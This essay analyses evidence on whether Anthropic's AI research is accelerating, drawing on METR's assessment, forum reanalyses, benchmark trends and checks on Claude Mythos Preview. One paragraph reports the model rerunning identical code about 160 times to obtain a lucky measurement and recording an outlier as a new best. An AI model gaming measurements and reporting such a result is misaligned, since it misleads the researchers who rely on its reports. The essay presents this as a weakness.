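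Readers cannot check the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

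Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had said only that it might do so imminently. Its staff now report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. For a 12-fold uplift, the formula above gives an overall pace of 2.2 to 2.6 times normal on Cotra's assumptions and about 1.6 times on those implied by Anthropic's April estimate. METR's figure of 1.9 falls between these results. The inputs are weak because people are poor judges of their own productivity. Cotra also warns that ideas get harder to find as research speeds up.

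### Two other readings of the same scores

METR describes the data with a single bend, but other descriptions also fit. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart several times with different models included. A jump at Mythos Preview fits quite well if the slope afterward is 1.63 times the old one, but a jump with no change in slope does not fit. Another version moves the change in slope to ten weeks after the early Mythos Preview, to allow time for a better model to affect research, and gives a new slope 1.69 times the old one.

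The choice between these makes a modest difference to forecasts. If the old pace was about 15 points a year, a ratio of 1.63 means a new pace of 25 points a year and a ratio of 1.9 means 29. After a year the two forecasts would differ by 4 points, or about three months of progress at the old pace. The choice matters more for identifying the cause, because a larger model can produce a jump without any speed-up in research, and attributing that jump to AI would exaggerate how much AI had helped. dprkay also warns that the error bars are wide enough for the apparent pattern to be noise, and that a straight line or a smooth curve might fit the true scores.

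The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024, argues that Anthropic's acceleration may have little to do with AI doing research. Each company's pace roughly doubled once. OpenAI's did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, a change also visible on the public ECI. On this view, the simplest explanation is that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

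This explains the size of the acceleration without assuming that AI sped up research, and it is compatible with METR's view that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It may not explain why the faster pace has lasted. One way to test the two explanations is to watch OpenAI, which has already had its speed-up from reasoning models. If AI is now accelerating research generally, OpenAI's pace should rise a second time.

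This may have happened already. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the public ECI in September. By November its successor was nearly tied with Fable 5.2, which the commenter in Lifland's thread puts at 173. A gain of about 7 points in two months is three times the usual pace of 14 a year. But two releases are weak evidence, and Epoch AI refits the index as new benchmarks arrive, which can move every leading model's score at once.

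### How the case does on the checks for breadth

The later scores are good evidence that the April result was not a fluke, but they come from an index, so they give little evidence of how many abilities improved. The table applies the checks that help distinguish a broad improvement from other explanations of the result.

| Check | Outcome for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Later models stay above the old trend | Passes, with a growing gap |
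| A model from the same company, tested at the same time, stays on trend | Passes, which makes a change in testing unlikely |
| The gain is similar in different fields | No clear difference between security and the overall index, but the estimates are imprecise |
| Abilities that are hard to grade improve too | Fails on the evidence available, which is mostly qualitative |
| Other developers make a similar jump | Weak evidence for a smaller one |
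| Most individual metrics are above trend | Impossible to run on public data |
| Past releases, analysed in the same way, rarely look as unusual | Anthropic ran a version, but outsiders cannot repeat it |

Claude Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of trend in security and 5 months ahead on the AECI. That 2-month gap is small compared with the interval for security alone, which runs from 3 to 13 months. The trend lines also differ, since one covers all developers and the other only Anthropic. Security attracted the attention because it had the most serious consequences, but these figures don't show that the model improved more in security than elsewhere.

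The clearest evidence against a very broad jump is in research judgment. In the April survey, only one of 18 Anthropic employees considered Mythos Preview a full replacement for an entry-level researcher. They listed weaknesses in taste, in checking its own work and in managing vague, week-long tasks. In one case, the model ran about 160 more experiments after finishing an optimization, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier of about two standard deviations as a new best. These abilities lagged even though Anthropic already had several people working full-time on such problems.

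Claude Mythos Preview did improve somewhat at research. External testers gave an early version an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. They noted that the problem was unusually easy to verify, and that the model still drew overconfident conclusions and judged its own ideas poorly. Nobody has published a trend for research judgment that would show whether this gain was larger than usual.

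The most direct test is to count how many individual metrics were above their own trends in each field. Anthropic has the scores to do this. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave it results on 212 benchmarks for a later model, Mythos 5.1. The public has only the combined index and a selection of results. Anthropic could publish the share of metrics above trend in each field, for Mythos Preview and earlier releases, without revealing any of the questions.
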